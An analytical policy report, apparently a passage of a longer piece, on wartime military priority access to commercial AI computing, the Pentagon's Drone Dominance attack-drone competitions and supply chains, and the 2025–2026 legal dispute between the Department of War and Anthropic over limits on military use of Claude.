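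The model suits computing less well than air travel. An airliner can easily alternate between carrying soldiers and tourists, but a data center that switches to secret work may need new network connections, new guards and a check of every machine. Companies also have less incentive to take part. Government travel is valuable to an airline with empty seats, whereas an AI company that is short of chips would give up computing power it badly needs. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to AI companies had ceilings of $200 million each, while 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 apiece would cost $3 billion. The Pentagon would therefore probably have to pay for the reserve directly rather than rely on the promise of other contracts.

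### What a claim would do to one cluster

A hypothetical case shows how much priority access could disrupt a company's training and customer service. A company has 100,000 chips at one site. It uses 60,000 to train a new model over a planned 90 days and the other 40,000 to serve customers, who need 36,000 at the busiest hour. On day 30 of the training run, the military claims 30,000 chips for 60 days. In this example, training speed falls in proportion to the number of chips lost.

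| Where the company finds the 30,000 chips | Customer demand it cannot meet at the busiest hour | Delay to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| All from customers | 72 percent | None |
| In proportion to current use | 22 percent | 18 days |
| All from training | None | 30 days |

The delay equals the number of chips taken from training times the length of the claim, divided by the number of chips the run normally uses. If all 30,000 chips are taken from training for 60 days, a run that normally uses 60,000 chips is delayed by 30,000 × 60 / 60,000, or 30 days.

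The switch itself would delay the training run only slightly. Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, so they would lose the work done since the last copy and the time needed to rearrange the run for fewer chips. Security requirements could be a bigger problem. If the military will not share a building with other customers, and each building holds 50,000 chips, a claim on 30,000 chips would make all 50,000 unavailable to other customers.

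At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the department would pay about $130 million, a small sum for a military in a major war. The company might lose much more if a rival released a better model during the delay, and the ordinary price would not cover that loss. Companies would therefore have reason to bargain hard in advance over which work would be interrupted. Taking chips from training disrupts the public least, since hospitals and banks keep their service, but it also slows American AI development during a war.

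### Priority for a race to AGI

Priority ratings can also speed up AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. It asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and to have the defense secretary give DX ratings to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

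A program with DX ratings could get chips, transformers and cooling equipment ahead of nearly all other buyers, including most of the military. It would have the same priority as missile submarines, but if the rating covered a whole industry, it would soon no longer determine whose orders were filled first. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* suggests that the Army could support a national effort with faster contracting, short call-ups of reservists to help build datacenters, and counterintelligence teams to help protect them.

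Superintelligence Strategy argues against a government project to build AGI because rivals would probably sabotage it. The White House's recommendation is much milder, since it would give the military access to computing power in a war and does not mention building AGI. But both would use the same legal tool. An agreement that covers any "national emergency" could let a president collect chips for one enormous training run, so limiting what the computing power may be used for would reassure rivals as well as companies.

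Superintelligence Strategy treats the number of AI chips a country has as a measure of its power, and it calls for chip plants at home because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan. It does not propose that the armed forces claim commercial computing in wartime, so priority access is an addition to its proposals. The addition follows easily from the paper's view of chips, since a government that counts them as national strength will want to be able to use them in a war.

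### Budget requests since the plan

As of November 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a priority-access agreement. This is weak evidence that none exists, because an emergency clause could be part of an ordinary cloud contract that the public cannot read.

The department has mostly asked for money for its own computers. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a request of $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal year 2027. An official said the request was in line with the Action Plan. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe hardened datacenters at several sites, approved for secret work. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

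The $46 billion was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026), it had no clear path, with Democrats about to take over both chambers of Congress. If the package fails, the department will depend more on commercial datacenters, so priority agreements will matter more.

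### Would pledged datacenters become targets?

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. China has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but it uses a similar definition. "Purpose" includes intended future use, so a published contract that promises a datacenter to the military would give an attacker evidence of that purpose before the military had used the datacenter. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

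The pledge may add little danger for the largest sites. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) argues that military networks already run on the same commercial power and servers as industry, and that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished". A speaker quoted by ExecutiveGov expects China to target concentrated datacenters regardless, "because if they can’t steal it, they will destroy it". Both points are plausible for sites that train frontier models or already serve the Pentagon, but less convincing for commercial sites with no military customers, where a pledge could add real danger.

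A pledged reserve of computing power that takes weeks to convert to emergency use is most vulnerable before conversion, which could give an enemy a reason to strike it at the start of a war. Spreading the reserve over many sites would weaken this incentive, because destroying any one site would achieve little.

Pledging a datacenter to America's war reserve of computing power complicates MAIM. Sabotage under that scheme should not look like the start of a war, but if the target is also part of the reserve, officials in Washington could reasonably suspect that an invasion is about to follow. Keeping the largest training sites out of the reserve would reduce the confusion, but it would also exclude some of the best computers.

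Superintelligence Strategy recommends remote locations for datacenters, but the armed forces are now inviting companies onto their bases. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* describes long-term leases of underused base land for commercial AI datacenters. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* cites an Army request for one at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, where several possible plots lie within half a mile of civilian housing. The military could write priority access into the leases, but an enemy attack on a datacenter could also endanger nearby troops and civilians. By June 2026, House appropriators had added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed datacenters on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

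## 2026: buying attack drones in quantity

In his July 2025 memorandum, Hegseth promised cheap drones for every squad but provided no money. Congress had provided some that month in the budget law. According to DroneXL (2026), the law set aside $2.5 billion for the domestic drone industry, of which just over $1 billion goes to a series of competitions called the Drone Dominance Program. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) describes the program as a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to carry out Trump's drone order.

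The program mostly buys one-way attack drones, which carry an explosive and destroy themselves when they hit the target. A typical model is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a soldier steers by watching live video from its camera.

Under the original four-phase plan, as the U.S. Army described it, orders would grow from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in the last. The price would fall from $5,000 to $2,300 a drone, and the number of suppliers would shrink from 12 to five. The total was to exceed 300,000 drones, but the Drone Dominance Program's website later listed a goal of more than 200,000 by 2027.

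### How a Gauntlet works

Each phase starts with a competition called a Gauntlet, in which service members fly the companies' drones at mock targets. The phase ends when the winners deliver the drones ordered from them. The Pentagon announces prices and approximate quantities beforehand, a purchase commitment of the kind Hegseth had asked for in 2025.

The procedure grew stricter in the second phase. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Pentagon purchasing channel, sets out four stages. A company first applies with a list of its drone's parts and photographs of its factory. It then brings at least 20 drones to a qualifying event at its own expense, where its own pilots fly them. A long-range drone must cover at least 10 kilometers. A drone for close quarters must fly through a window and into the next room despite radio interference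 like a city's.

About ten companies for each mission go on to a production test. Each receives a paid order for 120 drones, and a company that misses the deadline is eliminated and loses the payment. The test guards against a company winning with a few hand-built prototypes, but it proves little about mass production. Making 120 drones in five weeks requires about three or four a day, while a first-place order of 8,000 in five months requires more than 50 a day.

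In the Gauntlet, military operators fly the drones after about three days of training. The companies do not know the full scenarios in advance and cannot expect to help. Officials score how well each drone finds and hits targets, how the operators rate it, and how securely and quickly its maker can produce it. They publish the scores but not the calculations behind them.

About five companies win orders in each mission. The first-place company gets an order for 8,000 drones, and each lower place gets 1,000 fewer, down to 4,000 for fifth. Half the drones are due within two and a half months and the rest within five. The Pentagon pays 20 percent less for late drones and may cancel any still undelivered after eight months.

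### Results of the first two Gauntlets

Gauntlet I ran from February to March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. About 100 service members tested drones from 25 companies, with two hours of training on each system. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* lists three missions: hitting stationary targets 2.5 to 10 kilometers away without jamming, hitting a stationary target in an urban setting, and an optional night strike that did not affect the ranking. Eleven companies qualified for orders totaling 30,000 drones, worth up to $150 million.

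Skycutter, a London company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won with 99.3 points out of 100. Neros, from California, came second with 87.5. Further down, seven companies finished within three points of one another, so small differences in score affected how many drones the Pentagon would buy from each. Travis Metz, the program's manager, told senators that the leaderboard was "a snapshot" of how the invited companies did on these particular missions.

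Skycutter's drone trails a fiber-optic cable up to 20 kilometers long, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) credits the win to the cable's immunity to jamming. Defense Daily reports that the distance strikes took place without jamming. If so, that explanation is doubtful, but the cable would still have helped, because hills and buildings can block a radio signal but not one inside a cable.

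For Gauntlet II, 49 companies brought 79 designs to the qualifying event in June. Nineteen companies with 23 designs reached the final in August at Fort Carson, Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties. The operators attacked targets 15 kilometers away or at close quarters and repeated part of each run after dark, according to ExecutiveGov. In separate tests, the drones faced electronic warfare and other defenses.

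All 11 designs in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of the drones in Gauntlet I had reached 10, according to officials quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because the qualifying event had already removed designs that could not fly 10 kilometers, and companies with short-range drones could enter the other contest. But if the 24 percent refers to the 25 entrants of Gauntlet I, only six designs reached 10 kilometers then, so range did improve within half a year.

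Perennial Autonomy won the long-range contest, now called "deep strike", ahead of Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won the close-quarters contest, followed by ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. The department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from these companies. Military Times reports orders of 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, which match the amounts listed for their places in the published ranking table.

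Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected in March that six months between Gauntlets was too long, because Ukrainian producers she had visited were revising their drones every two weeks. Metz answered that Ukrainian companies had taken part and had promised to manufacture in the United States. That brings in Ukrainian designs but does not shorten the time between Gauntlets. The plans for the third phase do more to address her objection because they include a semi-permanent test site with jamming where companies could revise a drone within weeks. If designs go out of date that fast, a stockpile of 200,000 drones will lose value quickly, and the factories that can build the next version will be worth more.

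### Prices and output compared with Ukraine and China

Dividing $150 million by 30,000 drones gives $5,000 each for Gauntlet I. For Gauntlet II, $300 million and 60,000 drones give the same figure, but the drone itself became cheaper. The Pentagon set fixed prices of $4,500 for long-range drones and $3,500 for close-quarters ones, $1,000 less in each case than the targets in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, an earlier preview of the competition. Munitions cost extra, at $3,250 each, and at least 60 percent of the drones must come with a live or training one. The full bill for 60,000 drones, divided equally between the two missions, would be:

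| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 30,000 | $4,500 | $135 million |
| Close-quarters drones | 30,000 | $3,500 | $105 million |
| Munitions for 60 percent of the drones | 36,000 | $3,250 | $117 million |
| Total | | | $357 million |

That comes to about $5,950 per drone, and a long-range drone with its munition costs $7,750. The $300 million in the solicitation is a minimum, so the figures are compatible.

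Simple Ukrainian attack drones commonly cost a few hundred dollars. The American price is higher partly because it includes spare parts, training and one set of control equipment for every 20 drones. At the March hearing, Senator Roger Wicker said that American drones cost five to 25 times as much as Chinese equivalents. At that ratio, the Chinese equivalent of a $4,000 American drone would cost between $160 and $800.

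The gap in output is even wider. Skycutter's operations director told Axios that SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). At that rate, SkyFall could build all 30,000 drones of the Gauntlet I plan in about a week and the whole program's 200,000 in about seven weeks. Another Ukrainian company, Grim Tech, claims to deliver as many as 350,000 a month. Both figures come from businesses with a commercial interest in reporting high output, but even a tenth of SkyFall's figure would exceed what the Gauntlet I companies achieved together.

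The companies had shipped about 2,960 drones by early June, according to Tech Times, and 13,440 by 25 August, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. These counts imply a combined rate of about 4,000 a month, though some of the companies also had other customers.

Wicker put China's share of the world market for non-military small drones at more than 90 percent but gave no production figure for China. That share suggests how fast China could expand production in a war, because civilian quadcopters and small attack drones use many of the same parts. It does not measure how many attack drones the Chinese military buys.

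### Late deliveries and scarce parts

Superintelligence Strategy advises the United States to secure its supply of drone components. Delivery dates are a fair test of how far it has done so, because a company with a working design and a signed order cannot deliver drones without motors and batteries.

Most companies failed the test in the first phase. Roblin reports that they were to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the Gauntlet, the program's public tracker showed 13,440 of 22,320 drones delivered, or 60 percent. Only three of 11 companies had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones. Most others had delivered about half. These figures overstate the result, because the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted any drones from Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter or ModalAI. Faulty drones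 or slow paperwork may explain why it had not accepted them.

The order total is also well below the 30,000 that officials have repeatedly announced. Tech Times attributed a shortfall of 10,000 in June to a missing contract for Napatree Technology, which had finished third. Roblin puts individual orders at 1,500 to 3,000 drones, so one company cannot account for that shortfall. Either the Pentagon ordered fewer drones than it said, or the tracker is incomplete.

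Roblin infers that the delays are probably due to a shortage of parts that comply with American law, especially sensors, motors, batteries, computer chips, navigation systems and the electronic controllers that set each motor's speed. This is consistent with the commerce secretary's finding the same month that the industry still depended on foreign parts.

Section 848 allows Chinese motors and batteries, so it does not fully explain the shortage. Companies may have started looking for other suppliers early, because from August the program required motors and batteries from countries outside the banned group. That requirement closes the main gap in section 848 for these purchases, and the Pentagon plans to tighten the requirement in each phase.

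The scarce parts have different bottlenecks:

- **Motors.** A quadcopter has four, so 60,000 drones need 240,000 motors within five months, before spares.
- **Magnets.** Each motor contains small, strong magnets, usually made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. China makes about nine-tenths of them and has required export licenses for some types since April 2025. A motor from an allied country may therefore still depend on Chinese magnets.
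- **Batteries.** China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells. Attack drones need light cells that release their energy very quickly, and a plant that makes cells for electric cars cannot simply switch to them.
- **Cameras.** At least a fifth of the Gauntlet II drones must work at night, which means 12,000 low-light or thermal cameras. Many thermal cameras have lenses made of germanium, and China dominates its production.

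Chinese factories sell such parts to drone makers worldwide, and the volume keeps prices low. An American motor plant starts with few customers and has to charge more, so civilian drone makers buy elsewhere and the plant stays small. Wicker also blamed Chinese subsidies and predatory pricing. Large military orders can enable the plant to grow, but only if investors believe the orders will continue after the program ends. Roblin writes that officials knew about the shortage and meant the orders to expose it, so that suppliers would see the demand and expand. On that view, late deliveries are expected in 2026 but would be a more serious failure if they happened again in 2027.

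Neros did better, shipping all 2,400 of its drones by June and receiving a bonus order for 2,000 more. It had specialized early in making FPV drones in quantity. It now has to make almost six times as many drones as in its first order, under stricter rules on parts.

Those rules may also have kept out good drones. TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* reports that all four Gauntlet II entrants with direct ties to Ukrainian manufacturers missed the top five. One of them, Stellarion, blamed export permits and slow shipping, which made it harder to fit American components such as warheads. Companies with supply chains built around the war in Ukraine had the most to replace and the least time to do it. TechRadar calls this explanation plausible but unconfirmed. Weaker performance in the trials could also explain the result.

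### Perennial Autonomy and Eric Schmidt's advice

Schmidt, who co-wrote Superintelligence Strategy, founded the drone company Perennial Autonomy in 2023. TechRadar traces the company to his meetings with Ukrainian officials and lists its earlier names as White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. The company won the deep-strike contest with 80.1 points, 9.2 more than the runner-up. At the fixed prices, the order it received for 8,000 drones is worth $36 million, plus about $16 million for the minimum number of munitions.

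The company also has a Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million for counter-drone systems and other drones. By August it had replaced Napatree among the Gauntlet I suppliers, for reasons that remain unclear, and the tracker did not yet show any deliveries from it.

These orders make Schmidt's conflict of interest concrete, but they do not show that his advice was wrong or insincere. He started the company two years before the paper came out, which is consistent with a sincere belief that cheap drones were changing warfare, though the company also gave him a financial reason to say so. His work with Ukraine gave him knowledge that few people who write strategy papers have.

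The win also does not show that he influenced the government. Military operators flew the drones, and the other Gauntlet II winners have no apparent link to the paper. The Pentagon keeps its scoring calculations secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the result for any company on the list. The operators tested whether a drone can find and hit a target. A contest between American suppliers cannot settle the paper's claim that states need such drones in large numbers to keep up militarily.

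### Who chooses the target

The Department of War says it wants to field more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones, a term that could cover anything from steadier flight to software that decides what to attack. Neros is more specific about its winning model, the Archer AI, which can fly itself to "an operator-selected target", according to Military Times.

With this kind of guidance, a person finds and marks a target in the drone's video. Software then follows the marked shape from one image to the next and steers the drone toward it. This matters most in the last seconds of flight, when the ground may block the descending drone's radio link or a jammer near the target may overpower it. Unlike an older drone, one with terminal guidance continues toward the marked target after losing contact with its pilot.

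A person still chooses whom or what to attack. But if the link to the drone fails, that person cannot call off the attack when a civilian walks into view. The software may also lose the marked vehicle behind smoke and follow a similar one instead.

Perennial says its drone delivered "precise, autonomous engagement". The phrase could describe the same function or a more independent one. In its solicitation, the Pentagon expressed interest in automatic target recognition, drones that continue a mission after losing contact, and letting one operator control several drones at once, but required none of these.

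Automatic recognition could mean that software highlights a tank for the operator or selects the tank by itself. Even an operator who approves every target has less time to examine each one when five drones are approaching five targets, which is how approval turns into the reflexive clicking that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

### Later rounds and larger budgets

The Pentagon added a contest for reusable drones that drop bombs and return. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition* reports that the contest is worth $32 million for 1,200 aircraft. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that eight companies, six of them Ukrainian, competed at Camp Grayling, Michigan, on 13 November 2026. Swarm Defense, an American entrant, developed its prototype in two and a half weeks. The Pentagon does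 not appear to have named the winners by early December.

Applications for the third phase closed on 13 October, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page, and Military Times expects that phase to begin in spring 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance’s ‘More Complex’ Phase 3* reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones for at least $450 million, possibly with an option for 40,000 more.

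| Round | Drones planned | Planned spending | Spending per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet I | 30,000 | Up to $150 million | $5,000 |
| Gauntlet II | 60,000 | At least $300 million | At least $5,000 |
| Gauntlet 2.5 (bombers) | 1,200 | $32 million | About $26,700 |
| Gauntlet III | 60,000 | At least $450 million | At least $7,500 |

Spending per attack drone is rising, though officials originally expected the price to fall by more than half. Munitions and harder missions may explain much of the increase, so the bare drones could still be getting cheaper. Even so, the remaining budget limits how many drones can be bought in the final phase. If the bomber round comes out of the same budget, the four rounds cost at least $932 million of the $1.1 billion and leave at most $168 million. That would be at most $1,120 per drone for the 150,000 originally planned for the last phase. Reaching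 200,000 in total would take about 50,000 more, at no more than about $3,400 each, which is difficult but possible. Using the option in phase three would bring the total close to the goal sooner, but probably at a higher price.

The Pentagon may spend as much again on longer-range drones. Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge To Drone Dominance* (2026) reports a 25 November notice for a contest worth up to $500 million, with a demonstration in March 2027 and tests by military users in June.

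The $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is about 50 times the budget of the Drone Dominance Program. Congress had not settled the defense budget for fiscal year 2027 by early December. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, expected a total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted. A total that low would make it hard to fund the group's request in full.

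Money already committed is a better guide than the request. On 4 November the Pentagon said it had invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems over the past year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The more than 25,000 systems delivered to Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs US forces in the Middle East, cost about $782 million in total. More than 24,000 of them were for defense against drones, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

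Hegseth also plans a new headquarters for these weapons. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer should be operating by 1 October 2027. The command could develop tactics and training that suppliers cannot provide with the drones. It could also make the mistake, which Germany avoided with its tanks, of separating drone specialists from the infantry and armored units that need to fight alongside them.

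## From the July 2025 contracts to the dispute over limits on military use

When the first drone Gauntlet opened in February 2026, the Department of Defense (DOD) was already in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, over how the military could use the company's software. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all won DOD contracts in July 2025.

### The four awards

Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, and the DOD committed about one percent of that to OpenAI at signing. The July announcement gave no such figure for the other three companies. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* treats OpenAI's June agreement and July award as the same contract. On that reading, the four contracts could pay at most $800 million in total, and only if the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office exercised every option.

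These were small sums for both the companies and the Pentagon. Breaking Defense notes that OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors that March, 200 times the ceiling of its award. The full $800 million would be less than a tenth of one percent of the Pentagon's annual budget.

According to the announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows". A chatbot asked about a shortage of spare parts can write a plan for moving them, while an agent can also check the stock, file the transport requests and rebook the shipment if a flight is cancelled. Because an agent acts at each step, its errors accumulate. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step job without error only about 82 percent of the time.

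The office described the uses only in broad terms, such as warfighting, intelligence and business systems. It does not appear to have published a list of what the four companies delivered under the awards.

### How the models reached staff and classified networks

Much of the DOD's staff got access to AI models by other routes. In July 2025 the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office could already use several commercial models through an Army service powered by the company Ask Sage. Other staff had access to models built into software they already used, such as the data platform Advana and the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders combine intelligence. In December 2025 the DOD opened GenAI.mil, a website for its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff. The site first offered Google's Gemini, and over the next two months the department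 announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI.

Anthropic began classified work early. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the DOD began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The department also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

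How Claude Gov reaches military networks later became important in court. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which cloud companies and the DOD test before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users type. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which must also go through testing.

### Laboratories as military suppliers

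*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for armed forces to use AI widely, but it does not propose contracts with the leading AI laboratories, so the four awards go beyond its recommendations. They may also conflict with the paper's deterrence scheme, because a rival could see Pentagon contracts with the companies most likely to build superintelligence as the start of the state-led rush that Hendrycks and colleagues oppose.

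No one who wrote Superintelligence Strategy, and none of its critics at RAND, appears to have discussed the awards in these terms, so the arguments on both sides have to be inferred from the paper's premises.

The awards seem small enough to be compatible with deterrence. Even the full $200 million would buy far too few chips for a leading training project. The DOD was also paying to use models that the companies had already built for other customers. Because a copy of Claude on a military network keeps working without Anthropic, a rival could sabotage the training of the company's next model without disabling anything that American forces rely on. Washington would then have less reason to mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

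However, a foreign intelligence service may not know how the copies work, and American officials may not react so calmly. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was using Claude in March 2026 to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Sabotaging Anthropic that month would have meant attacking a wartime supplier.

The contracts alone seem a minor problem for deterrence. The DOD's later demand for unrestricted use of the best American models is a bigger one, because a planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the US government will treat the next model as its own. The two sides argued about surveillance and weapons, but neither appears to have proposed a clause on using the models to speed up AI research, the use Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

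### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the DOD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The DOD told the company to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Anthropic's terms for the DOD were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on a military network.

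Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei defended the surveillance ban by arguing that existing laws were not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. An agency can, for example, lawfully buy many kinds of commercial data about Americans, but it has never had enough analysts to combine them into a file on everyone. He defended the weapons ban mainly by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions where a mistake could kill people.

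Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the DOD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He took this as a demand for "an approval role" in operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Exceptions would have made the ban more flexible, but Michael had reason to dislike this arrangement, because an officer might have to wait for a company employee to answer the phone during an attack.

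In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every DOD contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was dangerous.

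### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the DOD wanted.

The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the DOD and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and ordered that it be designated a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defense.

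Michael put the justification in writing afterward, in a four-page memorandum he finished on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the DOD would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

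The DOD then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also cut off access to them. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that in 2026 it could lose at least half of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in total.

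The government kept working with Anthropic on other things. In April the company announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for cyber defense, and Amodei and White House officials discussed possible cooperation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the DOD, had begun deploying Mythos.

### Two laws and two rulings

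Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, in Title 10 of the US Code, applies only to the DOD. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets federal agencies exclude risky suppliers, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Title 10 designation | Supply Chain Security Act designation |
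|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent required? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| What led to the designation | Anthropic's public criticism, above all | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

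The early rulings differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that everyone agreed the DOD could stop using Claude and find another supplier, and that the question was whether the government had broken the law by going further.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the DOD obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The DOD had by then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted. MeriTalk explained that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

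In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its allegation that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government still distrusted Anthropic, but Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. The DOD had accepted similar restrictions for two years without calling them a risk. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first.

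She also found that Hegseth had no authority to tell contractors to cut all ties with the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* adds that she thought the DOD had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected this.

The D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the DOD had "ample support" for its finding of risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

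The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The timing cannot settle this, because Anthropic refused the contract term and publicized its refusal on the same day. Michael's memorandum has evidence for both views. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and that it rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The second statement makes it hard to accept the D.C. Circuit's conclusion that the company's public statements played no part in Hegseth's decision.

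### What "manipulate" means

Much of the D.C. Circuit case concerned the meaning of "manipulate" in the Supply Chain Security Act. The Act covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the words before "manipulate" describe hostile acts, so "manipulate" should mean something hostile too. The majority read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the Act requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

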